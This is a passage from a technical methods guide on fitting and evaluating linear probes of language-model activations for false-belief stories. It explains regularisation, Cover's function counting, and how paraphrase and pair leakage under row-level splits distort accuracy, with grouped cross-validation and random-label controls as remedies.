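where $y_i$ is 1 for a false-belief row and −1 for a true-belief row. The sum is small when every row scores well on its correct side of the boundary. The first term is the penalty, half the squared length of the weight vector. $C$ is the inverse regularisation strength, so a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. Bortoletto and colleagues set it to 10 and allowed up to 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS, an algorithm that improves the weights step by step, using recent steps to estimate how the slope changes. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever a hyperplane separates the data, because doubling a separating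 probe's weights and threshold always lowers the sum.

The scale of the activations affects the penalty, because smaller activations need larger weights to give the same scores. Between Yen's last two layers, the scale falls from 393 to 273, so the weights must grow by a factor of 1.44 and the penalty, which depends on the square of the weights, by 2.07. The same $C$ therefore regularises the last layer about twice as strongly, if the activations are otherwise alike.

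The usual remedy is to standardise each of the 4,096 numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can amplify noise, because numbers that hardly vary end up with the same spread as numbers that vary a lot. Dividing the whole layer by one constant avoids this.

The difference-of-means probe needs no iterative fitting. It takes the average activation of each class and uses the vector between them:

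$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{-}$$

The score of a row is $\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Marks and Tegmark recommend the direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ because logistic regression can give a direction tilted away from the one along which a feature varies. For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and a false belief moves the activation by (1, 0) and a true belief by (−1, 0). The order of mention, which is unrelated to the label, moves it by a further (1.8, 2.4) or (−1.8, −2.4).

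| Label | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| False belief | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| True belief | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| True belief | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means recovers exactly the direction in which the label moves the activation. With a threshold of zero, though, it misclassifies two of the four rows. Logistic regression with a weak penalty finds a direction near (0.8, −0.6), along which the effect of word order cancels out. It classifies all four rows correctly, but its direction is 37 degrees away from the label's. Logistic regression is therefore better for testing whether a linear probe can sort the stories, while the difference of means better estimates how the model's activations change with the label. In most of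 Marks and Tegmark's comparisons, adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations also moved the model's answers further than adding the logistic regression direction did.

A corrected version uses $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\theta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. This is linear discriminant analysis. Its direction matches that of logistic regression when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. With 800 training rows and 4,096 dimensions, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ has no inverse, so the experimenter must first reduce the number of dimensions or add a constant to the diagonal.

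When both classes have the same number of rows, the logistic regression direction approaches the plain difference of means as the penalty gets stronger ($C$ falls towards zero). An experimenter who plans to interpret the direction should therefore report $C$ and the angle between the two vectors.

### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, retrace his argument. Start with $p$ points in $n$ dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin that separates them under some labelling, and one new point. If a hyperplane that gives this labelling can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt either way gives the point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If not, the new point's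 label is fixed. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the count for $p$ points in $n-1$ dimensions:

$$C_{n,p+1}=C_{n,p}+C_{n-1,p}, \qquad C_{n,p}=2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

A probe's constant $b$ adds one dimension, so $n=3$ for four points in a plane. Of the 16 possible labellings, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are therefore separable. The other two group opposite corners of the square together, which is why no weighted sum of $s$ and $a$ could yield the protagonist label in Noor's story.

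When $p$ is no larger than $n$, the formula gives $2^p$, which is every possible labelling. The running dataset has 1,000 rows and the probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, so a hyperplane can separate the rows under any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. Training accuracy of 100% therefore carries no information about belief. Even the difference of means would correctly classify about 99% of 800 independent random training points with random labels, because each point shifts the mean of its own class towards itself.

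The published penalty does not prevent this either. For 800 independent, standardised random rows with random labels and $C=10$, the objective is about 5,545 when all weights are zero. Weights that give every row a score of 5 on its correct side reduce it to about 57, of which the penalty makes up only 3.

A probe can fit randomly permuted labels on its training rows, but it fails on held-out rows because the labels are unrelated to the activations. Bortoletto and colleagues found chance accuracy with permuted labels and concluded, too strongly, that high-dimensional probes cannot learn random label mappings. They also report that probes on early layers overfitted quickly, often within 10 iterations, and scored below chance on held-out rows. With fewer than 10 iterations, the scores rose to chance. Overfitting alone should leave a probe at chance, so the below-chance scores probably have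 a further cause, such as near-identical rows with opposite labels in the training and held-out sets.

Cover's count assumes the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no small group of them lines up by accident. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that this assumption usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures. The relevant number is then how many dimensions the data span, rather than the width of the activation. A thousand similar stories may well span far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

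### What fewer dimensions and stronger penalties change

Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, in which activations vary most. An experimenter can keep the first few and describe each activation by its position along them. Bortoletto and colleagues tried 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 components and could generally recover most of the original accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the full activations have.

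How much this limits memorisation depends on the paraphrases. Rotondo and colleagues extended Cover's count to groups of similar points that must share a label, as the five paraphrases of a version do. The closer the points in a group lie, the more the group behaves like a single point. With 80 training stimuli there are 800 rows but only 160 versions, and the two extremes look very different:

| Dimensions kept | Separable labellings if all 800 rows are unrelated | Separable labellings if the paraphrases of a version coincide |
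|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in $10^{218}$ | About 1 in $3 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 100 | About 1 in $10^{111}$ | 99.96% |
| 399 | Half | All |
| 4,096 | All | All |

The first two rows hold as upper limits, because *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that points outside general position never have more separable labellings than Cover's formula gives. Real paraphrases fall somewhere between the last two columns. With a hundred components, a probe may therefore be able to memorise nearly any labelling of the versions, and only a much smaller number, such as ten, rules this out in both cases.

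A stronger penalty works more gradually. It discourages the large weights a probe needs to separate rows that differ only slightly, but it doesn't rule out any labelling entirely.

Projection can also discard the information the experimenter wants, because it ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels. The key stories differ in names, objects and places, while the two versions of a paraphrase differ only in word order, so most of the variance probably has nothing to do with belief. The top components can instead capture surface features. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-7B's activations for number comparisons clustered by whether the text contained "eighty".

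Neither regularisation nor using fewer components removes a confound. A strongly regularised probe on ten components could still sort the Noor stories by whether they contain the word "not", and it would do equally well on new stories with the same confound.

### Choosing settings inside the training data

Everything estimated or chosen from the data has to come from the training stimuli alone: the means and standard deviations for scaling, the principal components, $C$, the layer, and the token or head if the experimenter tries several. Scaling and component analysis ignore the labels, so fitting them on all rows usually distorts the score only a little. Picking a layer or a penalty by its test score can bias the score much more, because it uses the test labels.

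Nested cross-validation separates choosing settings from testing the probe. An outer loop sets aside test stimuli, and an inner loop splits the remaining stimuli again to compare settings. In both loops, all ten rows of a stimulus stay on the same side of each split.

```
divide the 100 stimuli into 5 outer folds of 20
for each outer fold:
    test = its 20 stimuli; train = the other 80
    divide train into 5 inner folds of 16
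    for each layer, number of components k, and C:
        for each inner fold:
            fit the scaling on the other 64 stimuli
            fit k components on those scaled rows
            fit the probe on those components
            score it on the inner fold's 16 stimuli
        average the 5 scores
    choose the layer, k and C with the best average
    refit scaling, components and probe on all 80
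    score once on test
report the 5 test scores and their average
```

With 32 layers, three values of $k$ and four of $C$, nested cross-validation takes 9,600 inner fits and five final ones. If the selected layer differs between outer folds, the average score describes the whole procedure and not any one layer. To get a score for every layer, the experimenter fixes each layer in turn and uses the inner loop to select only $k$ and $C$.

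The inner loop can only find the settings that work best on stories like those in the training set. In Yen's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, held-out accuracy on the training task was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at the last layer (0.82). Yen then used the probes to separate claims that restored a biography's true year from claims that copied an altered one. On this task the last layer did better, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.63 at layer 20.

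## Splitting by stimulus and how paraphrases leak

The nested procedure above keeps all ten rows of a stimulus on the same side of every split. A row-level split instead picks 200 of the 1,000 rows at random for testing. Rows from the same stimulus then end up on both sides of the split, which can move a probe's score up or down by tens of percentage points.

### Paraphrase leakage

Suppose one wording of the false-belief version of Ines's story is in the test set. Four other rows reword the same version and have the same label. Each has roughly a 20% chance of being in the test set too, so the chance that all four are, leaving none in the training set, is about $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. About 99.8% of test rows therefore have at least one same-version paraphrase in the training set, and the average test row has 3.2 of them.

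Rewordings of a story share its people, object and plot, so their activations tend to lie close together. Since the probe can fit almost any labelling of its training rows, it can put each story's cluster on the correct side of its boundary without finding anything that false-belief stories have in common. A test row that rewords a training story then tends to fall in that story's cluster and get the correct label, so the test score rises but measures how well the probe identifies stories from its training set.

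Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with an invented medical example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. A classifier has to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed, using ten recordings from each of four people. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the classifier is tested on someone whose recordings were not in the training data, Saeb and colleagues put its accuracy at roughly 50%. If the recordings are split at random, accuracy is 100%, because a speed of 0.4 identifies a person whose diagnosis is already in the training data.

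How much a paraphrase leaks between the training and test sets depends on how much the rewording changes the activation. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of held-out questions. If activations shift that much between wordings, a probe gains less from training on another wording of the test story.

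### Pair leakage

The other version of a stimulus also lies nearby, but it has the opposite label. A smaller dataset with one wording per version, and therefore two rows per stimulus, isolates the effect of this other version. Under an 80/20 row-level split, the other version of a test row is in the training set with a probability of about 0.8.

Now suppose the probe learns nothing except which story a row belongs to. When the partner is in the training set, the probe gives the test row its partner's label, which is always wrong. When the partner is also in the test set, the probe has never seen the story and can only guess. Its expected accuracy is

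$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

When one row of a pair moves to the test set, only the opposite label for that story remains in the training set, so a probe that has learned nothing about belief scores about 10% instead of 50%. The below-chance scores that Bortoletto and colleagues found may have the same cause.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of public time-series datasets, found both effects in their most extreme form, with exact copies of test items in the training data. On PEMS-SF, a classifier correctly classified every test item that had a copy and 68.1% of the others. On Strawberry, it correctly classified 98.6% of the items without copies but none of those with copies, because some copies carried conflicting labels.

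### When the two effects cancel

The running dataset has both kinds of leakage. Under a row-level split, each test row has on average 3.2 training rows from the same stimulus with the same label and 4 with the opposite label. The arrangement of the activations determines which group has more influence, and this is easy to work out for the difference-of-means probe.

Let $y$ be 1 for a false-belief row and −1 for a true-belief row, and suppose that every row of stimulus $i$ has the activation

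$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{m}_i + y\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_i$ is what all ten rows of the stimulus share, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is how its two versions differ. We assume all these vectors are orthogonal to each other, so belief has no effect common to all stories, and the probe performs at chance on new stimuli.

If the two classes are equally large, the probe's direction is proportional to the sum of the training activations, each multiplied by its label. Only training rows from the test row's own stimulus affect its score. A training row with label $y_j$ contributes $y_j|\mathbf{m}|^2 + y|\mathbf{v}|^2$. With $k_s$ same-label rows and $k_o$ opposite-label rows from that stimulus in the training set, the probe classifies the test row correctly when

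$$(k_s-k_o)\,|\mathbf{m}|^2 + (k_s+k_o)\,|\mathbf{v}|^2 > 0$$

The first term is negative when opposite-label rows outnumber same-label ones. The second is never negative, because any row of the stimulus, whatever its label, shows which way its two versions differ. The result depends on the ratio $r = |\mathbf{v}|^2/|\mathbf{m}|^2$:

| $r$ | Expected accuracy with two rows per stimulus | Expected accuracy with ten rows per stimulus |
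|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.12 | 10% | 53% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 86% |
| Above 1 | 90% | Nearly 100% |

With a stimulus-level split, every entry in the table would be 50%. In the ten-row dataset, the two effects roughly cancel when $r$ is near one ninth. In the key stories, the two versions of a paraphrase differ only in word order, so $r$ may well be small and a row-level split could lower the score. If all rows of a group have the same label, as with Saeb's patients, $k_o$ is zero and leakage can only raise the score.

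*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports leakage in both directions in one project. The task was to tell from a model's activations which of two replies people had preferred. One probe read a single reply at a time, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. A probe that learned only which pair a reply came from would score 0.26 × 0.5 = 13%, and the actual probe scored 21.75%. When whole pairs were held out, the probe scored above chance.

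The project's other probe took the difference between the two replies' activations as input. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the sign and label reversed. The two rows therefore have no common part ($\mathbf{m}$ is zero), and training on one reveals the correct label for the other. The probe scored 84.5% when the data were split by row and between 56.5% and 61.5% when they were split by pair, depending on the set-up.

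The effects of leakage can cancel, so similar scores under grouped and row-level splits don't rule it out. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) demonstrates this on dialogues, where a classifier had to predict the next turn's act, such as a question or an offer. Moving from a grouped split to a row-level one raised a word-based classifier's overall score on one collection and lowered it on two others. But in all three, the scores for turns that repeated the previous act and for turns that changed it moved in opposite directions.

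### Why grouping matters in some experiments and not in others

The choice of split had a large effect on the measured accuracy of Yen's probe. The probe was trained on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages. Each example has two versions, one that agrees with the known answer and one that replaces it with a different name or date. The two versions are almost identical but have opposite labels. At layer 8, Yen measured an accuracy of 0.244 when splitting by row and 0.56 when keeping both versions of an example on the same side of the split, still far below the 0.88 at layer 20. Yen concludes that accuracy from a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer.

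Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that splitting by stimulus made almost no difference. They gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong intermediate answer planted, and used a probe to detect from the activations whether the text contained such an error. For each of 500 base problems, the probe's data included one clean text and two with the error. With ordinary folds, the best-layer AUC was between 0.991 and 0.997. Grouping the folds by base problem changed the AUC by at most 0.003, and four of the five models scored slightly higher with grouping.

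The simple model above may explain why the two results differ. If every activation also contains a component $y\,\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the same for all stimuli, the left side of the inequality gains a term $n|\mathbf{s}|^2$, where $n$ is the total number of training rows. In the running dataset this term is $800|\mathbf{s}|^2$, while a test row's own stimulus contributes at worst $-5|\mathbf{m}|^2$. The shared component therefore outweighs the worst case even if $\mathbf{s}$ is only a twelfth as long as $\mathbf{m}$. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the planted errors probably had a strong shared effect, so neighbouring rows made little difference. At layer 8 of Yen's model, an accuracy of 0.56 on new examples suggests that the shared effect was very weak, so the partners determined the score.

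This explanation is an inference, and neither paper tested it. Real activations are noisy, and logistic regression can give more weight to individual stories than a difference of means does. Scores near the maximum also have little room to rise. An experimenter can't know in advance whether the shared effect is strong enough, so a small difference in one study doesn't justify skipping grouping in another.

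The comparison by Goel and colleagues also covers only one kind of leakage. All 500 problems came from twelve templates, so holding out whole problems still leaves the same templates in both the training and test sets.

### Measured inflation in clinical data

Medical researchers have measured this error more often than probing researchers, because they routinely cut one person's recording into many short records. Saeb and his coauthors used phone-sensor data from 30 people to classify whether they were sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs or lying down. When they split the data by record, the classifier's error rate was about 2%, even with only two people. When they held out whole people, the error rate was 27% with two people and 9% with 30, and using more folds lowered the 30-person figure to about 7%.

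All the participants did these same activities, so recognising a person could not by itself reveal the label. The classifier probably did better because its training data included examples of how that person walks or sits. This is the role of $\mathbf{v}$ in the model above, and a belief probe could benefit in the same way from training data that include the difference between Ines's two versions.

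In a simulation, Saeb and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods was widest with few people and narrowed as individuals became harder to tell apart. Their simulated records had only 10 features each. With activations of 4,096 numbers, stories probably stay easy to tell apart even when there are many more of them, so adding stimuli may narrow the gap only slowly. Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 published studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones. The 28 that split by record reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for the rest.

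*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of split on electrical recordings of the brain. One neural network had to distinguish 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measured impairment. It classified 99.8% of two-second segments correctly when segments from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. On new people it was right 53.0% of the time, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

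A second network looked for epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. Brookshire and colleagues think the drop was smaller because each patient's recording contained both labels, so the network could not simply attach one label to each person. Belief stimuli resemble the seizure data in this respect. Only 17 of the 63 papers that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed clearly kept each person's data on one side of the train-test split.

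The size of the drop also depends on the classifier. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) used recordings from 121 children. Older methods based on hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points when the data were split by child instead of by segment, while a small neural network still reached 72.7% on new children.

### How to split by stimulus

Each stimulus gets an identifier before anyone paraphrases it, and every version and rewording keeps that identifier. Working out later which items belong together is unreliable, as *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) found with a collection that mixed original posts with altered copies. After a random split, a search for similar wording flagged 29% of the test records, but tracing each record to its original post showed that 50.2% had relatives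 in the training set. After a split that kept every copy with its original, the wording search flagged only 0.37% of test records.

Small technical faults can break such tracing too. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a program that matched generated sentences to the phrases they came from. The program failed on phrases that ended in a full stop because an earlier step had removed it. This affected 57 of 100 phrases, and it attributed some sentences to the wrong phrase without raising an error.

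Next, the experimenter makes the folds from the identifiers. A standard tool for this is GroupKFold, which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used to keep all the answers to a question on one side:

```
groups = data["stimulus"].to_numpy()
for train, test in GroupKFold(n_splits=5).split(X, y, groups):
    crossing = set(groups[train]) & set(groups[test])
    assert len(crossing) == 0
```

The last line stops the program if any stimulus is on both sides of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the same check for questions, after related rows on both sides had inflated its earlier results. If the inner folds aren't also grouped by stimulus, the experimenter may choose settings that score well because of the leak, and a clean final test can't undo that choice.

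In the running dataset, every training stimulus has five rows with each label, so its shared part $\mathbf{m}_i$ cancels exactly in the difference of means. Removing one false-belief paraphrase leaves four false-belief rows and five true-belief rows, so a little of $\mathbf{m}_i$ enters the probe's direction. This is another reason to remove paraphrases in pairs.

This also answers an objection from medicine. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), M. A. Little argues that even with splitting by subject, a classifier can still confuse a person's identity with the diagnosis. A story writer can avoid this by writing a true-belief and a false-belief version of every stimulus, whereas a doctor can't record the same person with and without Alzheimer's disease on the same day.

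The folds should also be similar in other ways. In the running dataset, each fold can take ten stimuli from each half, which keeps the order of mention balanced.

The last step is to look for near-duplicates across stimuli. A language model that writes 100 stories may produce two in which someone moves a key between coloured tins. Checking for word overlap alone can miss such matches. *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues, 2022) cites ELI5, a question-answering dataset whose builders had used word statistics to remove overlap between its training and test sets. Even so, 81% of its test questions were paraphrases of training questions.

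Fröbe and his coauthors compared search queries by the similarity of their sentence embeddings instead. One person labelled a sample of 100 pairs, and 0.91 was the lowest threshold at which 90% of the flagged pairs really matched. Two people then reviewed 827 of the flagged queries and found that 106 were about a different topic. The same threshold would not suit the key stories, which all have a similar structure, so the experimenter has to label a sample of story pairs and set a new one. Stimuli that are too similar can share a group identifier. If stimulus 1 matches stimulus 40 and stimulus 40 matches stimulus 72, all three belong in the same group.

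A few missed duplicates may do little harm. Fröbe and colleagues found that leaked queries often changed search quality only slightly, although they sometimes changed which system scored higher. In *LMD3* (2024), by Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, adding paraphrases of test questions to a language model's fine-tuning data raised its accuracy on those questions. *LMD3* still concludes that leakage at this scale probably doesn't invalidate benchmark results. But both studies mixed the leaked items into larger training sets. In a row-level split of the running dataset, nearly every test row has relatives among the 800 training rows.

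### Coarser groups and the claims they support

A stimulus is the smallest group that an experimenter should keep together, but sometimes a larger one is better. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (2026) treats the choice of unit as a matter of scientific design, because it determines what the score is evidence for. For a belief probe, the main options are these:

| What stays on one side | What a good score supports |
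|---|---|
| Single rows | At most, that the probe works on new rewordings of stories it was trained on |
| A stimulus | That it works on new stories of the same kind |
| All stories that share a name or object | That it also works with unfamiliar people and things |
| All stories built from one template | That it works on stories with a new structure |
| All stories from one generating prompt | That it works on stories written to new instructions |

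One familiar word in a test item can raise a probe's accuracy substantially. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe had to decide whether one word names a category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". Accuracy was above 90% when the more specific word had appeared in training, and below 60% when both words were new. The running dataset avoids this problem because each stimulus has its own names, object and places. In a dataset that uses the same ten names throughout, holding out a name means holding out every story that uses it.

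Templates are harder to separate than stimuli because the same template is often used for every stimulus. Suppose all 100 stimuli use the same five templates. To test a probe on new stimuli in a new template, the experimenter could train on 80 stimuli in four templates, which gives 640 rows, and test on the other 20 stimuli in the fifth template, which gives 40. The remaining 320 rows have to be left out because adding any of them to either set would put a stimulus or a template in both.

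Goel and colleagues tested a similar claim by holding out kinds of error. They trained the probe on four kinds, such as an answer that was ten times too large, and tested it on the fifth. The AUC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every kind of error. This is better evidence of a general signal than grouping by base problem, because the probe was not trained on the kind of error it had to detect.

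What is held out from training determines which claims a probe's test results can support. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a model moving through a small maze. They defined a state by the agent's position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open, and kept all occurrences of each state on the same side of the train-test split. Before the model began its reasoning, the probes correctly identified whether it held the key and whether the door was open in all held-out cases. But all the data came from one fixed maze, so the result supports a claim only about new states in that maze.

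Stories generated from the same prompt raise the same problem, because the language model may give them all the same tone or kind of ending. With ten prompts, the experimenter can hold out the stories from two at a time. If one prompt produced the whole dataset, no split can test whether the probe depends on these shared features, so the experimenter needs newly written stories.

Using larger groups also leaves fewer of them, which makes the score less certain. Suppose a probe's accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average is 1 point with 100 groups and about 2.9 points with 12, the number of scenarios that Trott and colleagues used. If those 12 scenarios were split into five folds, each fold would test only two or three. It is better to hold out one scenario at a time and report all 12 scores, because if the probe scored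 50 points lower on one scenario than on the others, the average would fall by only about 4 points.

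## Checking a finished result for leakage

An experimenter can test a probe score for leakage even if she inherited it from someone else's code or computed it before thinking about paraphrases. The most direct way is to rerun the analysis with folds grouped by stimulus identifier.

### Rerunning with grouped folds

The rerun should change only the folds and keep the same layer, penalty and number of components. Otherwise, the difference between the two scores would reflect the new settings as well as leakage.

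In five-fold cross-validation, every row gets one prediction under each kind of split, so the experimenter can compare the two accuracies for each stimulus. Suppose there are 100 stimuli, accuracy is 81% with row-level folds and 69% with stimulus-level folds, and the per-stimulus differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average difference is 30/√100 = 3 points, so the 12-point gap is four standard errors. The experimenter should report both scores, use the 69% as the result, and treat earlier scores from the same code with suspicion.

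A single row-level split is a poor basis for the comparison, because the result depends on which rows happen to be chosen for training. When Yen retrained a probe on 20 different training splits, the standard deviation of its AUC on the biography claims ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 across layers. Averaging over a similar number of splits makes the gap more reliable.

Saved predictions from the row-level split can reveal leakage without new training, even when paraphrase leakage and pair leakage cancel and leave no gap. For each test row, the experimenter counts how many of its siblings (the other rows of the same stimulus) were in the training set with the same label and how many with the opposite label. If the probe's predictions follow the labels of these training siblings, it will be more accurate on rows whose training siblings mostly share their label. If siblings have no effect, accuracy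 should be about the same whatever the counts.

### Scores below chance

A probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50% on a balanced test set. A much lower score requires information about the labels, because reversing the answers of a probe with 10% accuracy would make it right 90% of the time. Overfitting to noise can't provide that information, because it makes the predictions on new rows arbitrary.

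Exactly balancing a dataset can push a probe's accuracy below chance. For example, a set of factual statements might include ten about India, five true and five false, with a random split that puts two of the ten in the test set. Those two have the same label with probability 4/9. The training set then has five India statements with the opposite label and only three with the same label, so a probe that labels India statements by the training majority gets both wrong. Otherwise, the training set has four of each, and the probe can only guess. Its expected accuracy on the two test statements is 5/9 × 0.5, or about 28%. If the ten labels had been decided by independent coin tosses, the training majority would not help predict the other two.

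*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a methods paper on decoding brain data, describes a similar problem. It traces systematic below-chance accuracy to a mismatch between counterbalancing and cross-validation. The design is balanced over the whole experiment, but that balance can break in a training set, which contains only part of the data.

This can happen even when every stimulus stays whole. If the false-belief version is the longer one in 50 of the 100 stimuli and the shorter one in the other 50, length doesn't predict the label in the full dataset. But a random split might put 42 of the stimuli with a longer false-belief version in the training set of 80 and only 8 in the test set of 20, and a probe that relies on length would then score 40%. Over many random five-fold splits it would average about 42%. Holding out one stimulus at a time would bring the score to 0%, because the held-out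 stimulus always belongs to the kind that is in the minority among the other 99. Putting ten stimuli of each kind in every fold brings the expected score back to 50%.

A low score is also meaningful only if it is lower than chance variation would explain. If all 1,000 rows were independent, the standard error of a 50% score would be 1.6 points, and 45% would be about three standard errors below chance. But rows from one stimulus tend to be right or wrong together. If each stimulus were entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be 5 points, and 45% would be only one standard error below chance. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) reports confidence intervals of typically 10% for cross-validation in brain imaging. Low scores at several neighbouring layers add little evidence, because the residual stream carries much of the same content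 from layer to layer.

Some below-chance scores have causes other than leakage. A coding error that reverses the test labels gives the lowest scores at the layers where the probe works best, whereas pair leakage gives them where the activations contain little that all false-belief stories share. A probe can also score below chance on a task it wasn't trained on. Yen's probe, trained on the question-and-passage data with both versions of each example kept together, had AUCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two early layers when applied to the biography claims. Many randomly chosen directions scored just as low in that test. A direction learned on one task may rank the two classes in either order on another, so a below-chance score on a new task is weak evidence for any conclusion.

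### Random labels that keep siblings together

The next test replaces the real labels with random ones. The experimenter tosses a coin for each of the 100 stimuli and labels all ten of its rows with the result. Nothing in the stories predicts this label, so a probe can beat chance on test rows only by recognising their stimuli from the training set. Under a row-level split, an average of 7.2 of the other nine rows from a test row's stimulus are in the training set with the same label, so a probe that can tell the stories apart should score close to 100%. With stimulus-level folds, it should average 50%.

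One random labelling isn't enough for this check, because its score can have a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging over 100 labellings reduces that to about 0.5. Each stimulus's label should also be set by an independent coin toss. If the experimenter instead forces exactly 50 stimuli into each class, the class with more stimuli in the training set has fewer in the test set, so a probe that favours the training majority will score below 50%.

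This test depends on correct stimulus identifiers. If a language model wrote nearly the same story twice, as stimuli 1 and 40, the two copies get independent labels, and a probe that treats them as the same story scores no higher. The test therefore can't replace the search for near-duplicates.

Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler control that permutes the labels row by row. But this breaks the link between siblings' labels that leakage depends on. In the running dataset, a row has the same permuted label as any given sibling with probability 499/999. A probe that identifies every test story and copies a sibling's label is therefore right about half the time, the same as a probe that identifies none.

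Row-by-row shuffling can catch other mistakes. If the code scores the probe on its own training rows, accuracy stays high with shuffled labels. If the experimenter picks the best of 32 layers by test accuracy, the best shuffled score tends to exceed 50%. But shuffling can't detect surface cues, because it breaks the label's link to the word "not" as well as its link to belief.

Bortoletto and colleagues cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for their control, but the original design is different. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activation at that word. For their control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could then succeed on new sentences by memorising each word's label. They defined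 "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorising words could account for most of its success.

Tossing a coin to label each stimulus adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label. All items from the same stimulus share a label, as all occurrences of the same word do in the control task. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise, whereas here the random labels are used to check for leakage. Most words in their test sentences had also occurred in training. In a belief experiment with stimulus-level folds, no test stimulus occurs in training, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal should score 50% on average. A higher average points to a fault in the folds.

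Giving each stimulus a single random label tests whether a probe can recognise stories, but not whether this recognition raised or lowered the real score. In the real data, each stimulus has two versions with opposite labels, and the five paraphrases of each version share its label. A third kind of random label preserves this arrangement. For each stimulus, the experimenter tosses a coin and, on tails, swaps the labels of the two versions, so the positive label no longer consistently marks the false-belief version.

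In the simple model from the previous section, a row's activation was $\mathbf{m}_i + y\,\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{m}_i$ is what the stimulus's rows share and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is how its versions differ. Swapping the labels changes this to $\mathbf{m}_i - y'\,\mathbf{v}_i$, where $y'$ is the new label. Neither vector changes length, so siblings affect the score as before. Any difference between false-belief and true-belief rows that all stories share now has a random sign, so it no longer helps on new stories. The score under a row-level split therefore estimates what leakage alone would produce.

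| Labels | Expected accuracy, row-level split | Expected accuracy, stimulus-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled row by row | 50% | 50% |
| One coin toss per stimulus | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Versions swapped at random within each stimulus | From 26% to nearly 100%, depending on the activations | 50% |

These values come from the simple model, so real scores will be less clear-cut. They also assume that the experimenter changes only the labels. *The Same Analysis Approach* makes this a general rule that researchers should run their exact analysis on simulated null data, simulated confounds, control data and variables of the experimental design. For the stories of unequal length, they would give the probe each text's length instead of its activation. An average of 42% rather than 50% would then reveal the problem with the folds.

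The same habit can uncover faults other than leakage. In its second worked example, *The Same Analysis Approach* finds that a linear decoder can exploit a difference in variance. Suppose the scores of true-belief and false-belief rows both average 0, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for true-belief rows and 1 for false-belief rows. Almost all true-belief rows and 62% of false-belief rows then fall below a threshold of 0.3, which gives an accuracy of 69%.

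### The low early layers on BigToM

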